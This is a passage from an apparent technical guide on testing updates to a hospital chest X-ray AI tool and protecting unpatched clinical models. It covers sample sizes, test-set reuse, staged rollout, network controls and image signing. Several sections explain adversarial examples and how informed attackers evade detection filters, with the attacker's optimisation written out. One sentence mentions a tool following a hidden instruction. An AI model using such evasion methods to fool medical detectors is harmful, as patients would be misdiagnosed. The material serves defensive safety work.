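A model update is meant to change the scores, so testers cannot show that it is safe by checking that its scores match the old version's. They need images with confirmed diagnoses, which take a long time to collect for a rare condition.

Suppose the manufacturer expects the updated X-ray tool to have a sensitivity of 0.90 and wants to show that it is above 0.85. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a version whose sensitivity is only 0.85, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that reaches 0.90. The number of collapsed lungs it needs is approximately:

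n = (1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10))² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 283

The new version passes if it detects at least 251 of the 283 cases. The example hospital would need 71 days to collect them, plus the time to confirm the diagnoses. Twenty hospitals of the same size would need four days. Testing specificity the same way takes 283 healthy images, which one hospital collects in a day and a half.

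More ambitious claims need many more cases:

| What the manufacturer wants to show | Collapsed lungs needed | Days at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 0.85 | 283 | 71 |
| The same, with a 90% chance of passing a good version | 378 | 95 |
| Sensitivity above 0.85 for patients X-rayed in bed, if they make up a fifth of cases | 1,415 | 354 |
| Sensitivity above 0.88 | 1,549 | 388 |

All four rows assume a true sensitivity of 0.90. No single hospital can realistically test for a two-point loss before it installs an update, so it has to rely on the manufacturer for that. Its own test can only rule out larger losses.

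The people who make the diagnoses shouldn't see either version's predictions. Feng and colleagues mention an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Diagnosing delirium depends partly on judgement, so the assessors had to work without seeing the model's predictions, which might have influenced them.

### Subgroups, calibration and newly missed cases

An update can make a tool worse for some patients without changing its overall sensitivity. In the earlier example, 80% of cases were in patients who stood for the X-ray. The tool's sensitivity was 0.95 for them, 0.70 for patients in bed and 0.90 overall. If an update changes sensitivity to 0.97 for standing patients and 0.62 for those in bed, overall sensitivity is still 0.90. The patients in bed are probably the sickest, and the updated tool would miss 38% of their collapsed lungs instead of 30%. Testing each group separately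 takes over a thousand cases, as the table shows, so a manufacturer has to choose the few most important groups in advance.

Calibration needs a new check because a retrained model may give higher or lower scores for the same risk. The amount of testing depends on the type of update. The simplest is recalibration, in which the manufacturer leaves the model unchanged and converts its scores to new values. If the conversion doesn't change how images are ranked, the testers can concentrate on the threshold. Retraining the whole model can change any of its behavior. Feng and colleagues point out that simple updates are often highly effective in medicine, where new data arrive slowly and a complex update can fit noise. However, recalibration can't make a model harder to fool with altered images.

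The testers should also list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version detects 900 of 1,000 collapsed lungs and the new one detects 910. The new version may have found 10 more without missing any that the old one detected. If the two were equally good, all ten differences would favour the new version only about once in a thousand times. But the new version may instead have found 50 more and missed 40 that the old one detected. Chance alone would then produce a net gain that large about one time in six, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. At the example hospital, the new version would miss about 58 patients a year whom the old one would have flagged.

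A radiologist should check all 40 for what they have in common. If they have little in common, the trade may be acceptable. If most of them are small collapses next to a pacemaker, the new version has a weakness the old one lacked, and clinicians who have learned to trust the tool on such images will be slow to notice it.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The last test for a model update is to attack it with altered images, newly calculated for that version. An ordinary model will almost certainly fail. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training process. With the same symbols as before, and θ for the model's parameters, training now solves this problem:

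minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each training image, the program searches for the small change δ that makes the model most wrong, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gets the altered image right. Some methods add a second term that rewards correct answers on unaltered images, so the developer can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for resistance to these changes.

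Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, explain why making a model more robust to attack can make it less accurate. They altered medical images so that a model misclassified each one as a randomly chosen class, then labelled the images with those classes. To a specialist, the images would have looked unchanged and wrongly labelled. A new model trained only on these images still classified 82% of ordinary pneumonia X-rays correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It must have learned faint patterns that people can't see, that help classify real patients' images, and that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore such patterns, so the model loses the accuracy they provided.

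Adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' models by 2 to 12 percentage points across five types of medical image. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained models were 57% to 74% accurate, while the accuracy of the ordinary models fell to almost zero. If the X-ray tool lost 2 points of both sensitivity and specificity, the example hospital would miss 29 more collapsed lungs a year and get 4 more false alerts a day. A 12-point loss would raise the number of extra missed cases to 175 a year. Mouton and colleagues' range is a better guide than the single figure from Gerhart and Iyangar, whose paper reports results that partly contradict each other.

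Other researchers have reported smaller losses or none. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) found no statistically significant loss, but that model rates the image quality of CT scans and doesn't diagnose patients. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combined adversarial training with artificially varied images, and penalised the model for giving different answers to the original, varied and altered versions of an image. The researchers report high ordinary accuracy on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, but they tested their models with the same type of attack they had used in training, which may make the results look better than they are. The loss seems to depend on the task and the method, so a manufacturer has to measure it for its own product.

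Adversarial training may be more useful for handling ordinary changes in images than for resisting attacks, because a hospital is far more likely to buy a new scanner than to face someone altering its images. Mouton and colleagues also tested their models on images with added noise, blur or changed contrast. On retinal scans, accuracy was 28% for the ordinary model and 61% for the adversarially trained one. Results were similar for all the other image types except pneumonia X-rays, which unfortunately are the closest of the five types to the X-ray tool's own images. However, the test images were only 32 pixels wide and the faults were artificial. Mouton and colleagues also note that training on varied images, a simpler method, might achieve some of the same benefit.

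### Gradual decline through small losses

A manufacturer often only needs to show that an update isn't worse than the version it replaces by more than a set margin. That is reasonable for an update that adds support for a new scanner, for example, but the losses can add up. If the margin is 0.02, five updates in a row could each pass the test while lowering the X-ray tool's sensitivity by the full margin, taking it from 0.90 to 0.80. The example hospital would then miss 292 collapsed lungs a year instead of 146.

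Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for machine-learning models in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Compared with the current one, each proposed version slightly lowered either sensitivity or specificity and raised the other by half as much. The next version did the reverse. Under a policy that compared each version only with the last approved one, about nine updates passed, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and specificity fell by nearly as much.

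Comparing each version with the original kept sensitivity at 0.779, but this policy failed in a different simulation, where the versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A version only had to be acceptable compared with the mediocre original, so it could replace a much better version, and sensitivity ended at 0.749. When each version had to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it, sensitivity ended at 0.799. A plan that follows the FDA's advice and compares each version with both the original and the latest should avoid most of both problems.

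Strict tests delay good updates. When the simulated manufacturer retrained on more and more data, nearly every version was an improvement. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 under the strict policy and 0.922 when every version was released untested, although the final versions were about equally good. A manufacturer can't know in advance that every update will be good, but these results show that refusing or postponing an update can also harm patients.

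These policies also assume that the patients stay the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the relative merits of the versions keep changing over time, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while never updating would have given 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) examines the same difficulty, which is awkward because drift is a main reason for retraining. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic tests in between. For the X-ray tool, the full analysis would be a good time to collect a new set of test images.

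### Testing again until something passes

A manufacturer whose update fails its test will usually adjust the model and try again. Suppose it makes ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 0.85 and a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Making ten versions takes little effort, because training starts from random numbers and gives a different model each time. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models that differed only in those numbers varied by up to 0.056 in AUROC.

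The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, each version may have only a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, so the X-ray tool's test needs 550 cases of collapsed lung instead of 283.

Confirmed cases are expensive, so manufacturers are tempted to test every attempt on the same images. If they do, developers learn from the results and keep changes that raise the score, even those that only suit those particular images. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that once such information has reached the developer, the images can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense.

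In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team that included four FDA researchers, simulated a developer who exploits the test results. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. When each change was judged by an ordinary test, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

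Experience with ordinary photographs is more reassuring. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers collected new test images for two collections that developers had reused for years. Models lost 3% to 15% of their accuracy on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but the researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, and little to developers having fitted their models to the old ones. But those collections contain tens of thousands of images, and a test set with 283 collapsed lungs is much easier to fit by accident. Whatever its cause, the drop also shows that models can be less accurate on new images than on the original test set.

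Researchers have proposed several ways to reuse a test set safely. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a method related to techniques for protecting privacy, in which random noise hides the details of the test set from the developer. Feng, Pennello and colleagues object that methods of this type need more cases than most medical projects have. Their own approach works with smaller sets:

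1. An independent tester keeps the images and tells the developers only whether a version passed.
2. The manufacturer sets a limit, such as 10%, on the chance of ever approving an unacceptable version, and shares it out among the planned tests.
3. When a version passes, its share goes to later tests, so a manufacturer with good updates doesn't run out.
4. The calculation takes into account that successive versions are similar, which makes the correction less severe.

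In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 attempts, an average of two updates passed under the plain correction and 5.5 under the best version of this approach. The final models had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The advantage was smaller with real records, for a model that predicts dangerous falls in blood pressure. For the X-ray tool, the first step brings much of the benefit and requires almost no extra resources. It would frustrate the developers, because they would learn that a version had failed but not why.

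### The CrowdStrike outage

Even a well-tested update can fail in a hospital, because no test set contains every combination of scanner, server and network. Releasing the update in stages limits the damage if it fails.

The outage of 19 July 2024 shows why updates should be tested and released in stages. A defective CrowdStrike update crashed 45,000 computers at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, and staff switched to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. The article also cites a 2025 JAMA study that found network disruptions at 759 hospitals.

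CrowdStrike sent the update to customers around the world at once. It withdrew the faulty file within an hour and a half, but many computers that already had it could no longer start, and staff had to repair them by hand. Testing the update on a few dozen ordinary Windows machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault within minutes. The outage is therefore a very good reason not to send any update to every customer at once, but it does little to justify spending months on every security patch.

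A clinical model can fail this way even if its manufacturer does everything right. If the hospital owns the X-ray tool's Windows server, it probably runs its own security software there, and that software may update itself without notifying the tool's manufacturer. The hospital should find out whether it can delay such updates by a few hours on clinical servers.

### A release plan

For a manufacturer with 200 customers, each the size of the example hospital, a plan for the X-ray tool could look like this:

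| Stage | Model update | Urgent security patch |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Five hospitals, two weeks | None, or a few hours |
| First live use | The same five hospitals, two weeks | Five hospitals, one day |
| Wider release | 50 hospitals for two weeks, then the rest | The rest over two days |
| Reasons to stop | Unexpected missed cases, or too many alerts | Crashes, missing results or changed scores |

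During silent running, the new version scores every image but shows its results only to the testers, while clinicians keep using the old version. In two weeks, the five hospitals send 14,000 images with about 280 collapsed lungs, nearly as many as the main test needs. When the versions disagree on an image, a radiologist should review it the same day, because the new version may have found a collapsed lung that everyone else missed, and that patient would need treatment before the trial ends.

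Silent running makes less sense for an urgent patch, because the vulnerable version stays in use throughout. The replay of stored images has already compared the scores, and a day at a few hospitals should be enough to reveal crashes and connection problems.

Releasing the new version to a few hospitals first limits the number of patients it can harm. If its sensitivity were really 0.80, in two weeks it would miss 28 more collapsed lungs than the old version at five hospitals, or 1,120 more at all 200. The first five should differ in their scanners, patients and computer systems. Large teaching hospitals volunteer most readily, but a fault that appears only on an old portable scanner may never show up there.

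### Signed files and rollback

At every stage, the hospital must be sure that it is installing the manufacturer's file. The manufacturer calculates the file's digital fingerprint and signs it with a secret key. The product checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the file if even one number has changed. The signature should cover the threshold and other settings as well as the model, since an attacker could do harm by changing the threshold alone. A signature proves where a file came from, but not that it is safe to install. The file that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers was a genuine CrowdStrike file.

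The product should also refuse old versions, even though their signatures are valid. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. But the hospital may need to return to the previous version if an update goes wrong, so the manufacturer has to provide a controlled way to do it, such as a signed permission that names the version and expires after a few days.

Rollback works only if the hospital has kept the old model, threshold and software together. Nobody has tested the old threshold with the new model, or the reverse. The manufacturer should rehearse the rollback before release and check that the old version can read any results the new one has stored. The rollback should also work when the product won't start, which was the problem in July 2024. After rolling back a security patch, the hospital should restrict access to the tool until a corrected patch arrives.

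### Telling clinicians

Clinicians need to know about a model update before it reaches them, because they have learned from experience when to trust the old version. A useful notice for the X-ray tool would fit on half a page and give the version number and date, the old and new sensitivity and specificity, the expected number of alerts a day, and any type of image on which the new version does worse. It would also name someone to call about a suspicious result. The phrase "improved algorithm" gives a radiologist no useful information, and the manufacturers in Wu and colleagues' study often disclosed little more than that in the FDA's public files.

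For a security patch that leaves every score unchanged, clinicians only need to know when the tool will be unavailable. The staff who monitor the tool need the details of both security patches and model updates, because they have to record each new version in the change diary. After a model update, they must also recalculate the limits on their charts. If the new version raises an average of 30 alerts a day instead of 23, the old upper limit of 35 would produce a false alarm about once a week.

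## Protecting a model that cannot be updated

A hospital sometimes has to keep using a clinical model with a known weakness because the manufacturer is still testing a patch, a retrained model is waiting for clearance, or support has ended. The hospital can then put compensating controls around the product. These have to work for a few months if an update is under review, or until the hospital retires the product if it is no longer supported. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, warns that controls that worked when a hospital bought a device may no longer defend it against current threats.

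### Segmentation

Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. Microsegmentation does this for individual machines. The X-ray tool needs connections only to the PACS and the patient record, plus a link for maintenance. If only three of a hospital's 4,000 devices can reach the tool's server, an attacker who takes over a ward computer can't send the tool the malformed requests that exploit the DCMTK flaws.

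The main benefit is that an attack can't spread as easily. WannaCry infected 1,200 diagnostic devices, according to 24x7 Magazine, and many of them probably had no need to accept connections from office computers. Restricting outgoing traffic also helps, because a backdoor is much less useful to an outsider if the device can't reach the internet. The same article reports that in early 2025 US authorities found a backdoor built into a patient monitor, the Contec CMS8000.

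Segmentation also lets staff cut off one compromised machine and keep the others running. In Help Net Security's *Yes, but securely* (2026), Rocco Saviano, digital director of Italy's Istituto Nazionale Tumori, gives this as his main reason for using segmentation. The people who use the disconnected machine need a procedure for working without it. If a nurse at Saviano's hospital can't open a chemotherapy plan, staff use authorised alternative sources and make clinical checks rather than give the drugs from memory. They later enter what happened into the system.

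Most of the effort goes into finding out which connections the hospital needs. Computer Weekly's *Warum OT-Endpunkte zum Sicherheitsrisiko werden* recommends recording existing traffic, grouping devices by function and risk, and testing the new rules in a trial that blocks nothing before enforcing them. For the X-ray tool, the trial should last more than a month, because otherwise the rules might block a monthly backup that nobody remembered.

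Segmentation often fails because somebody puts a device in the wrong zone. Help Net Security's *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (2026) reports that the security company Claroty counted 14,624 game consoles on hospital networks, mostly in children's hospitals, and that 13,939 of them (95%) shared a network with working equipment. Claroty sells products for this problem, but the count suggests that many hospitals mostly don't enforce the zones they define. Even perfect segmentation does not stop an altered image, which reaches the tool from the PACS like any other image.

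### Restricted access

Access controls protect against dishonest insiders and people with stolen passwords, who could change the threshold or replace the model file. But they can also hinder clinical work. Preuveneers told Zorz that people work around controls that get in their way, and that hospitals therefore developed "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record at once and leaves the reason to be checked afterwards.

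The X-ray tool is an easier case because radiologists see its alerts in the PACS and never need to log in to its server. The hospital can limit server access to two or three named administrators, require a second proof of identity, and keep the manufacturer's remote link off except during agreed maintenance. None of this slows anyone treating a patient. Break-glass access shouldn't extend to the threshold, since no emergency requires changing it within minutes.

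Windows can be set to run only the programs on a permitted list. On an unsupported server, this is often more useful than antivirus software, which needs regular updates. The list does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in a permitted program, such as the tool's own copy of Java, because the harmful code runs inside that program. Access controls also fail in more ordinary ways, for example when administrators share one account.

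### A gateway that rebuilds files

A gateway between the PACS and the tool can check each incoming file and write a new one that contains only the expected parts. This stops damaged files meant to crash the tool, as well as programs hidden in images. For example, an attacker can hide part of a working program in the first 128 bytes of a DICOM file, which most viewers ignore. The gateway fills those bytes with zeros.

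The gateway adds a short delay and sometimes rejects a genuine image, perhaps from an old scanner that doesn't follow the standard exactly. Rejected images should go to a radiologist with the label "not analysed". If the gateway breaks down, the tool gets no images.

A gateway must also read untrusted files, so it can have the same flaws as the product it protects. DICOM gateways are new on the security firm Forescout's 2026 list of the riskiest devices, according to Computer Weekly. If the gateway uses an old version of DCMTK, a single malicious file could compromise both. The hospital should choose a gateway that uses different software from the product, or at least one that it can patch the day a fix appears. The gateway also can't detect an adversarial example, because the file is valid.

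### Signed images

The scanner, or a small computer beside it, can sign each image with a secret key as soon as the image is created. The gateway checks the signature before the image reaches the tool. If someone alters an image in the PACS to show a false collapsed lung, the signature no longer matches. This is the best available protection against forgeries like those in the CT-GAN experiment. Encrypting the connections is easier and stops tampering in transit, but it does not protect stored images.

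To sign images, staff need a system for issuing and replacing keys, and many old scanners can't sign anything. Correcting a misspelt name also invalidates a signature over the whole file. Signing only the pixels avoids that, but an attacker could then swap two patients' genuine images. Signing the pixels together with the examination number is a reasonable compromise.

A signature can't prove that an image was genuine when it was signed. A clinic that alters its own images before signing them will pass every signature check, and such a clinic has the clearest financial motive of any attacker.

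### Filters for adversarial examples

Simple input checks are worthwhile because the gateway can reject an X-ray of a foot, an image at the wrong resolution, or one from a scanner that the manufacturer never tested. Adversarial examples need a different kind of filter, since they look like ordinary chest X-rays. Blurring often removes the attacker's pattern, so one common filter runs the model on the original image and a slightly blurred copy, and raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than a set amount.

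Such filters can do very well in tests where the attacker doesn't know about them. Ma and colleagues, who found medical images easier to attack than ordinary photographs, also found altered ones easier to detect, with AUROCs above 0.98. But an attacker who expects a filter can include it in the calculation. Let D be the filter's level of suspicion and λ a number that sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding it. The problem becomes:

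maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ × D(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker now needs a change that both fools the model and passes the filter, and such a change usually exists. In the simplified X-ray tool, changing all 1,000,000 pixels lowered the score by 0.2, but a score of 0.75 has to drop by only slightly more than 0.13 to fall below the threshold of 0.62. Changing about 650,000 pixels is enough, so the attacker can adjust the remaining 350,000 until the filter accepts the image.

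Researchers learned this repeatedly with ordinary photographs. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on hiding the information that attackers use to find δ, and they defeated six of those completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the inventors had tried to test them against informed attackers.

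The same happened with medical images. Yao, He and colleagues (2021), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, made the altered images resemble normal ones inside the neural network, which got them past several detectors. Petersen and colleagues wrote a year later that nobody should consider adversarial robustness in medicine solved. Later medical work, such as the 2025 tests by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, doesn't overturn that judgement.

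A filter also produces false alarms. If it flags 1% of genuine images, the example hospital would get 730 false alarms a year and perhaps one attack or none, so staff will soon start dismissing the alarms. A filter may still stop a careless attacker, so a cheap one has some value, but a high detection rate in a brochure is weak evidence of safety. The hospital should ask for the detection rate against an attacker who knows the filter, and for the share of genuine images the filter rejects on each make of scanner.

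### Limits on what the output can trigger

All the safeguards so far are meant to keep bad inputs away from the model. Limiting what the model's output can do reduces the harm from any wrong answer, whether from an attack, drift or an ordinary mistake. For example, the X-ray tool could be allowed to move an image up the reading list but never to remove one, order a scan or send a patient home.

For AI systems that can act on their own, Black Book Research's *Black Book Report Warns Hospital AI Adoption Is Outpacing Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) recommends fixed rules and human approval for clinical orders and medication. It also recommends giving such a system no more rights than the person it assists. This is a market-research company's press release and offers no evidence that the limits work. The advice is still sensible, because a note-drafting tool that follows a hidden instruction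 does much less damage if it can't send a prescription.

These limits reduce the time the model was meant to save. They can also be incomplete, because reordering a reading list is itself an action. If a radiologist needs three minutes per image and an attacker causes 40 false alerts, a patient whose collapsed lung the tool missed could wait two extra hours. A rule that no image may wait longer than an hour would limit the damage. Limits also weaken over time, for instance when someone connects the alerts to the CT booking system years later without checking what the original assessment assumed.

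### Do clinicians catch wrong outputs?

Many safety arguments rely on a clinician to make the final check. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch far fewer errors after seeing a wrong answer from a model.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this on chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 images on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They read the images first without help and later with results that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. On the images where the false result was "normal", the radiologists missed 2.7% of cases without the AI and 33% with it. When the system outlined suspicious areas on the images it flagged, they missed 21%.

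Experience helps clinicians catch wrong suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

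These studies were small and included more errors than a working system would make, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their readings. The X-ray tool misses 146 collapsed lungs a year. At the lower rate from the first study, 2.7%, radiologists would overlook 4 of those, and at the higher rate, 33%, they would overlook 48. The true rate for collapsed lungs could be quite different, but a safety assessment shouldn't assume that it is close to zero.

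The hospital's monitoring records already list the tool's confirmed misses, so staff can count how many of those the radiologist found on the first reading. If radiologists found few of them, they could write down their own opinion before they see the alert. This takes extra time, and it works less well when the tool also sorts the reading list, because an image's position then reveals the alert. Like any reading procedure, it also doesn't help much against a convincing forgery.

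### When a safeguard changes the device

A hospital can usually add a firewall rule without changing the validated product. But if it adds a filter that alters the images, for example by smoothing or compressing them, it is using the model outside its validated conditions, because the manufacturer tested the model on images straight from the scanner.

Suppose a smoothing filter lowers every score by 0.03. Images that would have scored between 0.62 and 0.65 lose their alerts. If 5% of the tool's true alerts fall in that range, sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.855, and the example hospital misses about 66 more collapsed lungs a year. That is a lot of missed cases to accept for protection against an attack that nobody has documented. Depending on the filter's effect, regulators might also consider the hospital a remanufacturer.

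It is safer for the filter to inspect a copy and pass on the original unchanged. A gateway that rebuilds files should copy every pixel value exactly and keep any field the model uses, such as the size of a pixel in millimetres. Staff can check this by sending a week's 1,400 images through the gateway and comparing the pixels and the model's scores with those from the originals. Anything installed on the server itself, including the list of permitted programs, normally needs the manufacturer's approval. The best time to get it is while the manufacturer still supports the product.

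### Duties for old devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from many countries that writes common guidance, divides a device's life into four phases: development, support, limited support and end of support. In limited support, the manufacturer has stopped selling the device but may still issue patches, and after the end of support it issues none.

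Health-ISAC's *Exploring the Cybersecurity Roles of Manufacturers and Healthcare Organizations* (2025) uses these phases to suggest who should do what. Health-ISAC is an organisation through which health companies share information about threats. Part of its sample division looks like this:

| Task | Support | Limited support | After end of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor users and access | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
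| Monitor network traffic | Manufacturer | Hospital | Hospital |
| Apply security patches | Manufacturer | Hospital | No patches |
| Apply other updates | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | No updates |
| Respond to incidents | Both | Both | Hospital |

A hospital should check this table against the product before copying it into a contract. Few manufacturers can see a hospital's network traffic, even during full support. The hospital also can't apply patches in the third phase if the manufacturer forbids patches it hasn't validated, as Philips does. Someone has to validate those patches, and the table doesn't list who.

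The manufacturer's duties after support ends are less clear. Health-ISAC reads the IMDRF guidance as leaving the manufacturer responsible for watching for severe risks and responding if necessary, but notes that the FDA's guidance doesn't explicitly require this. A hospital that wants to be warned about these risks should therefore get that promise in writing.

An earlier paper, Health-ISAC's *Moving from Shared to Defined Responsibility*, argues that "shared responsibility" is too vague and that naming who does each task reduces the risk of failure. It proposes a matrix showing who does the work, who answers for it, who advises and who must be told. It includes an example for software-only devices, where the hospital owns the operating system and confusion is most likely. For the X-ray tool, the matrix could make the IT engineer responsible for installing a Windows patch and the manufacturer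 responsible for confirming within ten days that the tool still works.

### Planning retirement

The IMDRF recommends that manufacturers give two to three years' notice before support ends. Health-ISAC advises hospitals to assess the risk at least once a year as that date approaches and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

Support for the X-ray tool ends in December 2028, so the hospital should hear about it by December 2026. Suppose buying a replacement takes nine months and connecting it takes three. The hospital then needs 71 days to collect 283 cases of collapsed lung from its own images for the test, plus time to confirm the diagnoses. The project would take about 15 months in total, so it should start by September 2027. Many hospitals would wait for the budget round after support ends and then use an unsupported tool for a year or more.

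After the new tool goes live, staff still have to finish retiring the old one. They have to remove its accounts and network rules, because a forgotten rule leaves a path into the PACS. They should archive the old model file, its settings and its logs in case someone later questions a diagnosis, and then erase the patient data from the server.

### What contracts should require

A hospital has most influence before it buys. In the United States, the Health Sector Coordinating Council (2025) publishes a model contract that hospitals and manufacturers negotiated together. The second version includes these duties for the supplier:

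- report every uncontrolled risk within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability, and within two more days describe the planned fix and any compensating controls
- list all ports, services and accounts, and disable those that the product doesn't need
- build in features that protect the product's intended use even after an attacker has compromised it, and tell the customer what they are
- securely erase or destroy customer data before disposing of returned products, and keep a record of it

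These terms would have helped with most of the problems described so far, but they leave gaps. The supplier decides which risks count as uncontrolled. Thirty days is also a long time, since attackers sometimes try to exploit a new flaw within a day of its disclosure. If a product can't yet encrypt its data or meet the login requirements, the supplier may offer a plan to comply within two years, which is a large part of some products' remaining life.

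A contract should also define what its dates mean. Gates (2023) observes in *Defining End of Life for Medical Devices* that everyone has a different opinion of what "end of life" means. A hospital might think it means the last day of security patches, while the manufacturer means the last day of sales.

The model contract covers medical products in general, so a buyer of a clinical model should add a few terms. These should require the manufacturer to supply the model file's fingerprint and a set of test images with their expected scores, state which changes to an image the model tolerates, approve a list of safeguards the hospital may install, and keep validating the tool on supported operating systems. RAPS reports that the MITRE study recommends exploring modular designs, which let manufacturers replace an ageing part without replacing the whole product. The X-ray tool could then move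 to a newer version of Windows and keep its model.

### The X-ray tool on an unsupported server

Suppose the replacement is late and the hospital still uses the X-ray tool in spring 2029. The manufacturer has stopped issuing patches, and Microsoft's support for Windows Server 2019 has ended too. The hospital could protect the tool like this:

| Safeguard | Setting | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
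| Segmentation | Only the gateway, the PACS, the patient record and one maintenance computer can reach the server; no internet | An attacker who controls one of those four |
| Restricted access | Two named administrators; remote link removed; only listed programs run | A dishonest administrator, or a flaw in a listed program |
| Gateway | Rebuilds each file and copies the pixels exactly | A flaw in the gateway itself |
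| Signed images | Signed at the scanner, checked at the gateway | Images altered before signing, and old scanners that can't sign |
| Input checks | Chest X-rays from tested scanners only | Adversarial examples |
| Output limits | Can only move images up the list; no image waits over an hour | Delays of up to an hour |
| Clinician confirmation | A radiologist reads every image and records an opinion before seeing the alert | Forged images, and errors the radiologist also makes |

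The rows aren't independent, because whoever controls the PACS can use a permitted connection to attack the server, and can delete images or findings without invalidating a signature. The hospital therefore gains more from patching the PACS promptly than from adding another filter in front of the tool.

The danger also grows with time, because every new flaw in Windows, Java or DCMTK stays open on this server, so a setup that is acceptable now may not be in a few months. AI may also help attackers exploit each flaw sooner, as Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics warned in a report covered by *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* in Becker's Hospital Review.

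None of these safeguards corrects drift. If the hospital buys a new scanner and sensitivity falls to 0.80, the charts will show the drop, but no manufacturer will retrain the model. The entry in the hospital's exception log should therefore set a minimum sensitivity as well as an expiry date, and name the person who must act when the tool reaches either.

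## Choosing between patching, waiting and switching off

Safeguards around a flawed model still leave some risk, so the hospital and the manufacturer have to choose whether to release a fix before it is fully tested, keep using the model until testing finishes, or switch it off until then. Any of these can harm patients, and a rough calculation helps to compare them.

### Comparing expected harm

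Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For the three options, it is:

- waiting: T × h × H
- releasing early: q × R × D
- switching off: T × B

T is the number of days until testing ends, h is the daily chance of a successful attack, and H is the harm such an attack would do. For an early release, q is the chance that the fix makes the model worse, R is the extra harm a worse model does each day, and D is the number of days until somebody notices. B is the model's daily benefit.

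Suppose an attacker can crash the X-ray tool with a malformed image, and the manufacturer fixes the flaw by replacing the code that reads pixel values. The new code could change the scores, so the manufacturer wants to run the full test on 283 collapsed lungs, which takes 71 days at the example hospital. With invented figures for the rest, the expected harm is:

- **Waiting:** an attack silences the tool for 5 days and costs 5 × 3.6 = 18 true alerts. The expected loss is 71 × h × 18, or 1,278 × h.
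- **Releasing early:** there is a 10% chance that sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80, which costs 0.4 alerts a day. Staff notice after 69 confirmed cases, or about 17 days, by which time the tool has missed 6.9 more cases than it should. The expected loss is 0.10 × 6.9 = 0.69 alerts.
- **Switching off:** the hospital loses 71 × 3.6 alerts, or about 256.

Early release is better than waiting if 1,278 × h exceeds 0.69, meaning h is above about 0.05% a day. At that threshold, the chance of a successful attack over the whole wait is roughly 4%, equivalent to one successful attack every five years. If q is 50%, the threshold rises fivefold to 0.27% a day, or about one successful attack a year. For a retrained model, 50% may not be too pessimistic, since all six of Wu and colleagues' retrained models did worse at their original hospital.

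| Daily chance of attack | Alerts lost by waiting | Better choice if q is 10% | Better choice if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.13 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | Release early | Wait |
| 0.5% | 6.4 | Release early | Release early |

Switching off is by far the worst choice here. The hospital would lose the tool for 71 days to avoid a five-day outage, so switching off would be better than waiting only if the daily chance of attack were above 20%.

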